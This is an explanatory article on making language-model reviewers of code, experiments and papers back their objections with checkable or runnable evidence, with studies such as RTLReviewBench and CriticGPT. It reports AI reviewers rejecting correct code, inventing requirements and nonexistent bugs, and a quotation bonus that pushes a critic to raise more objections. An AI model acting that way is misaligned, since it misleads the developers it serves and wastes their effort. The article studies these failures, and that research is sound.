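# Requiring language-model reviewers to back their critiques with evidence that can be checked or run

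## What it means for a critique to carry its own evidence

Language models now review software, experiments and research papers. They return objections, such as that a function mishandles an empty list or that an experiment leaks test data into training. Some of these objections describe flaws that do not exist, and someone has to spend time finding out that nothing is wrong. Software papers often call such an objection a hallucinated bug or a false positive. One remedy is to accept an objection only if the reviewer attaches evidence that another party can check.

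A free-text verdict is a prose judgement or a score with nothing attached that someone else can check mechanically. A grounded critique supports its objection with something a reader can inspect, such as a quoted line, a log entry or a test result. A critique is executable if its evidence can be run, for instance a failing test, a counterexample or a script that repeats the experiment.

### Trusting an objection or redoing the work

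Developers already spend effort on sorting good objections from bad ones. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, nearly all of whom had encountered AI review comments. Among those who answered the questions about such comments, 89% had checked whether they were valid or relevant, 35% received inaccurate comments at least half the time, and 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. One interviewee would not run AI review on a colleague's code because whoever runs it has to verify everything it reports. These are self-reports from a single company, and they do not measure how much time developers lost. Still, developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of code than those who did not, though heavy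 workloads may have led them to use the tools.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that reports that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. A person who receives only the answer "yes" can either believe it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly and only needs to work on the maze if the path is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the program reached that answer.

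Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments in which people took advice from an AI system. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the system together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people gained as much when they saw only the system's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they sorted the results, and none of the tasks involved reviewing code or a scientific paper.

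Their arithmetic also shows why an unreliable reviewer can be useful. Take a person who gets a task right 80% of the time and an AI adviser that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the adviser is right, the pair reaches 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 82%. This assumes that checking takes no effort and is never wrong. Checking a proposed path through the maze can show that a path exists, but an illegal path does not show that none exists. Similarly, if a reviewer's evidence fails the check, that does not show that the work is sound.

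Computer scientists have long followed the rule of checking the certificate that comes with a result instead of trusting whoever produced it. In the 1980s, Blum and Kannan began studying how to check what an ordinary program returns on a given input. In proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee introduced in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), an operating-system kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the recipient then has to trust only a simple proof validator and the soundness of its own policy. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, and a small separate program checks the witness. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) trace the adoption of this design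 in LEDA, a software library, to a 1993 bug report. A researcher sent the library's developers a graph that their program had declared impossible to draw without crossing edges, together with a drawing that had none. The drawing immediately proved the program wrong, while finding the bug took days. Checkers need scrutiny too, since a published version of one LEDA checker left out a necessary test.

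That drawing was a critique that carried its own evidence. Proof-carrying code requires the producer to show that the work is sound, whereas this kind of critique requires the critic to show that it is unsound.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can report nonexistent flaws and miss real ones, and requiring evidence may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 submissions, of which 40 contain one flaw each and 60 are sound. It rejects each submission by naming one flaw, accepts it, or abstains by answering that the evidence is inconclusive. For simplicity, assume that every rejection of a flawed submission names the real flaw.

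| Reviewer's answer | 40 flawed submissions | 60 sound submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 30 | 15 |
| Accept | 6 | 35 |
| Abstain | 4 | 10 |

Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are correct (30 of 45 in the table, or 67%). Recall, which some papers call catch, is the share of real flaws it reports (30 of 40, or 75%). Over-rejection is the share of sound work it rejects (15 of 60, or 25%). Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, keep abstentions in the denominators of recall and over-rejection, so a reviewer cannot raise its recall by declining hard cases. They also report coverage, the share of cases the reviewer decides (86 of 100), and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong (21 of 86, or 24%).

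Suppose 40 of 100 submissions are flawed. A reviewer that rejects all 100 has perfect recall because it catches all 40, but it also rejects all 60 sound submissions, so its over-rejection rate is 100%. Its precision is 40%, the same as the share of submissions that are flawed. A reviewer that always abstains rejects no sound work but also finds no flaws.

Precision also depends on the share of submissions that are flawed. If the reviewer in the table had the same recall and over-rejection rate on 200 submissions, of which only 20 were flawed, it would make 15 correct objections and 45 false ones, and its precision would drop from 67% to 25%. A benchmark with many planted flaws can therefore overstate the precision of a reviewer that will mostly read sound work. Real reviewers also sometimes reject flawed work for a wrong reason, and a count of verdicts alone treats those rejections as correct.

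All these counts assume that somebody knows which submissions are flawed. An oracle is whatever determines the correct behaviour or result, so that a test can pass or fail. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It returns "false" for 1900, and confirming that this is right requires a rule from outside the program, that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict. It might be a written specification, an independent implementation, or only what a language model learned in training. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict without a specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the oracle to the question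 of whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the code, and notes that engineers may disagree on the answer.

### One leak, four forms of evidence

Suppose a paper reports that a classifier answers 1,760 of 2,000 test items correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Unknown to the authors, 400 of the test items also occur in the training data, and the classifier answers all 400 correctly. This is data leakage, which *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually inflates the reported performance, because the relationship is absent from the cases that the scientific claim is about. An overlap of 20% is plausible. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2% of the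 test items in a standard collection of scanned documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

If a reviewer writes only "there may be leakage", the reader still has to obtain the data, work out how it was split, decide what counts as the same item, search for matches, and estimate how the matches affected the score. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 papers that document errors across 17 fields, affecting 329 studies, and all 20 reported leakage. A reviewer that made the same claim about every machine-learning paper would sometimes be right, but it wouldn't help anyone find the leak.

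A reviewer can narrow the search by quoting the line that splits the data, such as `train, test = random_split(rows)`. A text search can confirm that the reviewer didn't make the line up. The line is a reason for concern because a random split can spread duplicates across the two sets, as the reporting checklist *REFORMS* (2023) warns. But the same line could appear in code where all duplicates had already been removed, so the reader must still check whether `rows` contains any. The reader must also check whether this line produced the split behind the 88% or sits in an abandoned script. How much a quotation proves depends on the question. Fok and Weld note that a highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles where Einstein was born, but a few highlighted phrases do not settle whether a film review is favourable overall.

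The reviewer can turn the suspicion into a test by writing an assertion, a few lines of code that load both sets, count the items they share, and stop with an error unless the count is zero. The reader runs it and finds 400 shared items. The reader no longer has to take the reviewer's word for the overlap, but still has to check that the test loaded the files the authors used and that it failed because of the overlap. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, separate failures that expose a defect from failures caused by a test that does not compile or a faulty environment. They also recommend recording who proposed the input, who determined the expected output and what validates that expectation. Here the expected output is zero shared items, a rule that few machine-learning researchers would dispute. Ordinary software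 seldom has such a clear rule, so a test can fail even when the code has no bug.

It is harder to decide what the test should count as "the same item". Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited collections of programs that researchers convert into images for classification. In one of them, MalNet-Tiny, comparing file hashes (short fingerprints of the files) finds no overlap between training and test data. But 14.9% of the test images match a training image pixel for pixel, because two program files can differ in a signing certificate and still produce the same image. A criterion that is too loose causes the opposite error and reports duplicates that don't exist. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a common detector of near-identical images on a set of chest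 X-rays in which stricter checks had found no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. An assertion built on that detector would fail every time on any machine, even though the objection it was meant to support was false.

The count of 400 limits the possible effect on the score but doesn't determine it. The classifier made 240 errors in all. If every error fell on the 1,600 clean items, its accuracy there is 1,360 out of 1,600, or 85%. If none did, it is 100%. A reader can therefore tell from the assertion's result and the paper's own figure, before any rerun, that the classifier's accuracy on the clean items is at least 85%.

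To find the actual value, the reviewer removes the 400 shared items and rescores the same trained classifier on the remaining 1,600. It gets 85%, the bottom of the range. The reader still has to check that the script used the published classifier and scoring code and dropped only the shared items. At this sample size, the result also has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Leakage explains the whole three-point drop only if the shared items were otherwise no easier than the clean ones. Duplicates tend to cluster in certain categories, so removing them changes the mix of categories. In the scanned documents, 82% of the test items in the category "specification" have a counterpart in the training set, compared with 2% in "file folder". If the classifier would have got 97% of the 400 shared items right without having seen them, its score on the full test set would have been 87.4%,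 and leakage would account for only 0.6 of the three points. Reweighting the clean items to restore the original mix of categories corrects for part of this difference in difficulty.

If a reviewer also retrains the classifier on deduplicated data, the smaller training set could also cause a drop in accuracy. Larson and Leach addressed this by adding more copies of a training set's own images to it. Accuracy did not improve, so they could attribute the drop they had measured to test images that had a copy in the training set.

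None of the four forms shows whether 85% supports the paper's claim. If the claim is that the classifier beats an earlier method that scored 80%, it is probably still true. If the earlier method scored 86%, somebody has to find out whether that score came from the same leaky test set. If the claim is that the classifier works on data from elsewhere, the 1,600 clean items may provide little evidence either way. Some flaws in experiments cannot be tested with runnable checks.

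The audit of brain-scan collections by Vangala and colleagues shows that a score can hold up without supporting the claim based on it. When they removed every duplicated image from the test set of the most widely used collection, accuracy, averaged over the diagnostic classes, changed by less than one percentage point on average across nine kinds of network. But 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from patients who also had images in the training data. A simple model that read only file properties, such as size and dimensions, told tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Rerunning the networks on the deduplicated images would therefore have roughly confirmed the reported scores without showing that the networks recognise tumours.

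## How often reviewers without evidence object to sound work

The simplest AI reviewer reads the work and returns a free-text verdict without running anything. How often such a reviewer objects to sound work is easiest to measure on code, because tests can show whether a program meets its specification.

### Hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with one correct and one buggy module. The correct module passes its testbench, a program that simulates the circuit and checks its outputs, and the buggy one fails. In 97 pairs, the bug is a mistake a language model made while writing the code, and in the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. The reviewer had no tools. It received the specification and one of the two modules, and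 answered "correct", "buggy" or "abstain" with a short reason.

Eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but rejection rates for correct modules ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. In total, the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times.

Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct detections to see whether the reviewers had rejected buggy modules for the right reasons. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each reason with the specification, both modules and the failing simulation output, without knowing which reviewer had written it. A third model settled disagreements. In 94% of the detections, the reviewer had identified the real defect. The judges labelled another 50 reasons as describing a defect that did not exist, and a person who checked all 50 confirmed 48. Another 23 reasons were too vague to identify a defect.

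The failures were concentrated in a few models. Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the real defect every time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 47 of its 84 detections. GPT-4.1 made nine false claims. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one module whose reset was wrong, but they objected to a legal language construct and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed a sound line and left the bug in place. Small differences between models in this audit mean little, because both judges favoured explanations from their own company's models. The judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by up to nine points.

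The 94% covers only rejections of buggy modules. If the 325 rejections of correct modules are included, about 76% of all objections named a real defect. The table's last column gives this share for each model, calculated from Mahmud's counts.

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Objections that named a real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 98% |
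| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 58% |

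These shares would be lower if fewer than half of the modules were buggy. If one module in ten were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, 27% of GPT-5.4's objections would be to buggy modules, down from 77%.

Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejections. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements that the specification did not contain, or called legal constructs invalid. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported with 98% confidence that a shift operation would cut a number off at four bits. A simulation would have shown that Verilog instead widens the number to eight bits, the size of the variable that receives it.

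The testbenches were sometimes wrong too. Mahmud removed six more pairs in which the "buggy" module worked as specified and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing and initial values. Those six pairs had accounted for half of the missed bugs. One of the remaining "correct" modules contradicts its specification. All twelve models rejected it, apparently correctly, so 12 of the 325 false rejections are doubtful, including one of the two made by Claude Haiku 5.5.

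Some of the over-rejection came from asking for the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and then reached the opposite conclusion. When Mahmud put the reason first and told the models to trace the signals step by step, GPT-4.1's over-rejection fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Gemma 4's fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, and it missed no more bugs than before. The order mattered more than the instruction to trace the signals. In the three models that gained most, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict lowered it by about 1.

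Asking the same model several times did not help. Mahmud took the majority of five answers per module from each of three models, but all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Majority voting cannot remove a false objection that a model repeats consistently.

### Code judged against a written specification

Language-model reviewers also tend to reject correct code in ordinary software, and the wording of the request can make this worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections, each with a correct and a buggy program. The models judged every program under three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second asked for the same verdict followed by a brief explanation. The third asked for the verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation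 and a corrected program. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs in the two larger collections.

| Model | Collection | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
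| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | HumanEval | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | MBPP | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation alone raised over-rejection in six of the ten rows and lowered it in four. Asking for a fix as well raised it above the verdict-only rate in all ten. GPT-4o changed most. On HumanEval, it rejected 43 correct programs under the shortest prompt and 120 under the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none. That is about 19 more false objections for each additional bug it caught. These models are older than the best ones in Mahmud's test, so their over-rejection rates are a poor guide to current reviewers,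 though the differences between prompts are more informative.

Jin and Chen's results are also compatible with Mahmud's finding that reasoning before the verdict helps, since their prompts asked for the verdict first. Jin and Chen think that asking for explanations and repairs pushes models towards finding fault.

The explanations seldom gave a reader much to check. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections, and 48% were broad claims that the algorithm was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% were claims of a boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needs "less than or equal to"), and 12% were based on a misreading of the specification.

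When the models correctly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, their explanations matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. This is well below Mahmud's 94%, but the measure is harsh. In one example from Jin and Chen, the explanation identifies the faulty loop condition and gives the correct condition, but it counts as a mismatch because it describes the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark classifies it as a wrong value.

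Jin and Chen then put the proposed fixes to use. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both programs pass and give the same outputs. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
- The original passes and the fix fails. The fix broke working code, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
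- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The extra tests may demand more than the specification does, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, over-rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any collection. The starting rates differ from those in the table above (by ten points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval), so these reductions are approximate.

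The larger problem is that the filter uses tests that a reviewer often won't have. In the first three outcomes, the final verdict depends only on whether the original program passes. A team with tests that good could run them without asking a model. Only the comparison of the two programs' outputs could work without an oracle. If the outputs match on every input tried, the reviewer has not shown that its objection affects what the program does. If they differ, somebody still has to decide which output is right.

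### Comments on research papers

Models trained to criticise code, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, and models that review AI-run experiments also make false objections. The rate is harder to establish for comments on research papers, because no test suite can check whether a criticism is correct.

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model. The figure was 92% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper and 79% for the one they rated lowest. These AI reviewers had to attach quotations and could run code, so the result does not describe reviewers that only read the paper. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues,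 2026) reused the ratings but counted only misstatements about the paper itself, leaving out errors of judgement such as exaggerating a minor issue. Under that definition, 2.5% of the human and AI comments were wrong. In a separate set of reviews from natural-language processing, the rate was 4.8%.

A reviewer can also keep its error rate low by saying little that could be wrong. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports 0.32 hallucinated claims per human review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. One explanation it offers is that AI reviewers are more cautious and engage with papers more superficially.

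In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 800 reviewer claims twice. The claims came from ordinary reviews of 84 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the discussion between authors and reviewers for the first label, and only the manuscript for the second. A person decided whenever the two models disagreed, which happened for about four in ten claims.

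Of the claims, 189 (24%) were unsupported when judged by the discussion and 141 (18%) when judged by the manuscript. Another 359 (45%) could not be settled from the manuscript. The two labels matched for only 175 claims. Neither the 24% nor the 18% is a rate of false objections, because authors have an interest in disputing criticism and a claim taken from a review may describe the paper rather than object to it.

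Two annotators also labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and the automated labels agreed with theirs 90% of the time. This mainly supports the labels from the discussions, because the annotators marked 13% of their claims as undetermined, close to the 11% in the discussion labels and far from the 45% in the manuscript labels. Models did poorly at reproducing the manuscript labels on their own. The best agreed with 51% of them, when a search step picked out relevant passages, and answering "undetermined" every time would have scored 45%.

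Experts have trouble with the same judgement. For *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), Ou, Walden and colleagues examined 60 reviews of 41 rejected NeurIPS papers and marked 168 weaknesses in which the reviewer disputed something the paper claimed. They could tie 120 of these to a specific claim. The other 48 may still be correct, because a reviewer may be disputing a paper's broader message. In a pilot on five reviews, the annotators barely agreed on whether a weakness was well founded, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

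Ou and colleagues also gave four models, including GPT-4o and o1, claims that reviewers had disputed and asked them to identify a weakness in each. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that more than 80% of the models' objections differed from the reviewer's own. A different objection can be correct, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong either. But when the researchers read the objections, they found that many were too generic, and that in some the model wrongly denied that the paper discussed the claim.

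### Asking for more words

Telling models to be more specific had little effect. Ou and colleagues asked the same four models to rewrite the weaknesses reviewers had listed to be more specific and better tied to the paper. Two people compared 20 rewrites per model with the originals, and for every model their most common verdict was a tie. Some rewrites were worse. One reviewer had begun an objection with "Line 78", and GPT-4o's more polished version left out the line number.

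A model can meet a request for an explanation without giving evidence, by writing a plausible paragraph, even about a flaw that does not exist. Jin and Chen recommend that a reviewer cite the exact requirement that the code violates and give an input on which it fails. A reader can then look up the requirement and run the program on that input. If the output is correct, the reader can reject that objection without working out whether the rest of the explanation makes sense.

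## Critiques tied to quoted lines of code in CriticGPT

The simplest evidence a reviewer can attach to an objection is a quotation of the passage it objects to. OpenAI used this format in 2024 for CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, and CriticGPT was meant to help such contractors notice mistakes they would otherwise miss (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

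CriticGPT takes a question and an answer, and returns passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function tests whether the file's full path starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT quotes the line with this test and comments that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A reader who looks at that line can quickly confirm this by trying a path such as `/safedir2/notes`.

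### Training on inserted bugs

To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a comment on each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They could run an existing critic model on the altered code. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that this critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. A separate reward model learned to predict the overall rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

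Contractors could check critiques against the inserted bugs. They agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations. But checking against a known bug only showed whether a critique had found that bug. Contractors still had to judge whether any other objections in the critique were real.

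### A search that forces new quotations

CriticGPT's critiques also went through a search procedure, which OpenAI called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to quote a passage and comment on it. The model writes four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from both, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. It then adds another opening marker, and the model writes four continuations of each.
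4. The program again keeps the best two and repeats the process until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, which makes 28. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quotations.

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two quotations, and another has a score of 1.4 and four quotations. The first scores higher with a bonus of 0.2 per quotation, by 2.4 to 2.2, but the second scores higher with a bonus of 0.4, by 3.0 to 2.8. OpenAI tried four bonus sizes, which produced averages of between two and five quotations per critique. For most of its results, it used the size that produced an average of four.

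In this procedure, a quotation mainly makes the model raise another objection. The model has to continue after each opening marker even if it has run out of real flaws, and the reward model has to filter out the invented ones. McAleese and colleagues describe no step that compares the quoted text with the code or tests whether the comment is true. They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain a false objection. The size of the bonus sets the balance between catching bugs and avoiding false objections. When they ran the search with ChatGPT instead of CriticGPT, the critiques became more complete but never reached high precision.

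### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

For comparison, contractors wrote their own critiques, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They reported a median of five years of Python experience and could run the code. Contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons on code with natural errors, which an earlier contractor had already spotted. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the human reviewers made fewer comments. They also mention that some contractors did not know the relevant software libraries and that some bugs were hard to spot.

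CriticGPT made false objections and trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, and their rate of false and trivial objections was between the human rate and the model's. No setting of the bonus gave the model alone as good a combination of the two. McAleese and colleagues do not report whether starting from CriticGPT's critiques saved the contractors time.

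The raters' overall preferences barely reflected this improvement. They preferred the edited critiques to purely human ones in 60% of comparisons, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone. A preference rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a reviewer avoids false objections.

The study also does not measure what the quotations contributed, because OpenAI did not test a version without them. ChatGPT received the same prompt and followed the same format, so CriticGPT's advantage over it came from its training and the search.

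Another experiment tested whether critiques helped contractors pick the correct solution to a hard programming-contest problem. They saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose without running the code. Critiques from an early critic, without the search, did not help significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions per problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic could not spot the bugs in them either, so quoting the code could not help readers find them.

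CriticGPT, again without the search, also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT objected to, and the critique itself may have swayed the contractors. In the other 76% of cases, the objection was false, too minor to matter much, or unconvincing.

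### What a program can check about a quotation

A text search can confirm that a quoted line exists, but the program also needs the quotation's location because short passages recur. For example, `return None` appears twice in ChatGPT's file-opening function.

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how often a text search finds the wrong source for a value. They introduce SymGen, a method in which a model summarises a basketball game from a table of statistics. Where a number belongs, the model writes the name of the table field that holds it, and a program fills in the value. The researchers judged more than 99% of these references correct. When they instead searched the table for each value in the finished text, they found the intended field only 35% to 46% of the time, since several fields can hold the same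 number. A code reviewer could similarly give a file and line number and let a program insert the text, so the reviewer could not misquote the code.

But an exact quotation may not support the objection. CriticGPT reviewed an encryption function and quoted two lines exactly, so a text search would accept both quotations. One line imports the encryption library, and CriticGPT warned that the name used in the import could clash with an outdated library. The other encrypts the message, and CriticGPT objected that the code discards the authentication tag, which the recipient needs to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments describes a bug that does not exist, but they don't say which. Discarding the tag is a real weakness, so the false objection is probably the one about the import.

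Some real flaws are also hard to quote. If a function lacks a necessary check, a reviewer can only point to where the check should be, because no existing line is faulty. Other bugs arise from the interaction of many lines. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs of this kind, and most of their code samples were short.

Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues (2026) built a mechanical check of references into *FLOW-A11Y*, a system that tests whether websites are accessible to people with disabilities. An AI agent carries out a task in a browser, such as searching for a national park and moving through the results with the keyboard, while a program records key presses, page changes and which element is selected. A language model then judges the recording against accessibility rules.

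A program checks the evidence in three steps. Before the model sees anything, the program confirms that the recording contains the kind of evidence the rule requires. If the agent never pressed a key, for instance, a rule about keyboard use gets the verdict "incomplete", which is a form of abstention. If the model reports a failure or a warning, it must name the supporting entries in the recording, and the program changes the verdict to "incomplete" if it can't find them all. Finally, the program reduces a failure to a warning if the entries are only indirect evidence, such as a missing label that had no recorded effect on the interaction.

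An earlier version with weaker checks left 35 invalid references in its results, and the final version left none. This is expected because the final version withdraws any verdict with an invalid reference, so the changes in precision and recall are more informative. Precision on reported failures rose from 23.5% to 41.4%, while recall fell from 72.7% to 38.7%. The two runs covered different sets of judgements (630 and 765), and several parts of the system had changed, so Fliti and colleagues do not attribute these differences to the evidence checks alone.

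The final version reported 29 failures. According to the researchers' labels, 17 of these were wrong, even though every reference was valid. The website met the rule in 12 cases, the rule did not apply in three, and the problem deserved only a warning in two. The system also failed to report 19 of the 31 real failures. It passed seven, gave six a warning and marked six as incomplete. The percentages are imprecise with so few failures, but many false objections can remain after a program has confirmed that all the cited evidence exists.

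### How people use linked evidence

Someone still has to decide whether the quoted code supports the objection. Researchers have tested how well people make similar judgments about AI answers that come with links, highlights or source passages. Most of these experiments were not about code, but accepting a wrong answer in them corresponds to accepting a false objection in code review.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries against a table of statistics. With SymGen's links, they could hover over a number to see which field it came from. On average, they took 20% less time to decide with the links, and found errors equally often. The test favoured the links because the researchers had created each error by replacing a reference with one to a different field, so hovering over the wrong number revealed the mistake.

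Highlights can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their answers used them. They then showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the marked facts in colour, and the other saw the same answers without highlights. Students who saw highlights were faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong ones.

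In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants received the full article, three passages picked by a search program, or an explanation by a language model that had been told to justify the answer. The table shows the results of both experiments. For Irons and colleagues, the last two columns are calculated from their overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

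| Experiment | What people saw | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answer without highlights | 62 | 79% | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answer with highlights | 47 | 84% | 55% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% |

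The wrong answers that Nguyen's students accepted show how accurate highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two and answered two, but the passage mentioned a third. In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Checking that the highlighted text exists would not catch either error.

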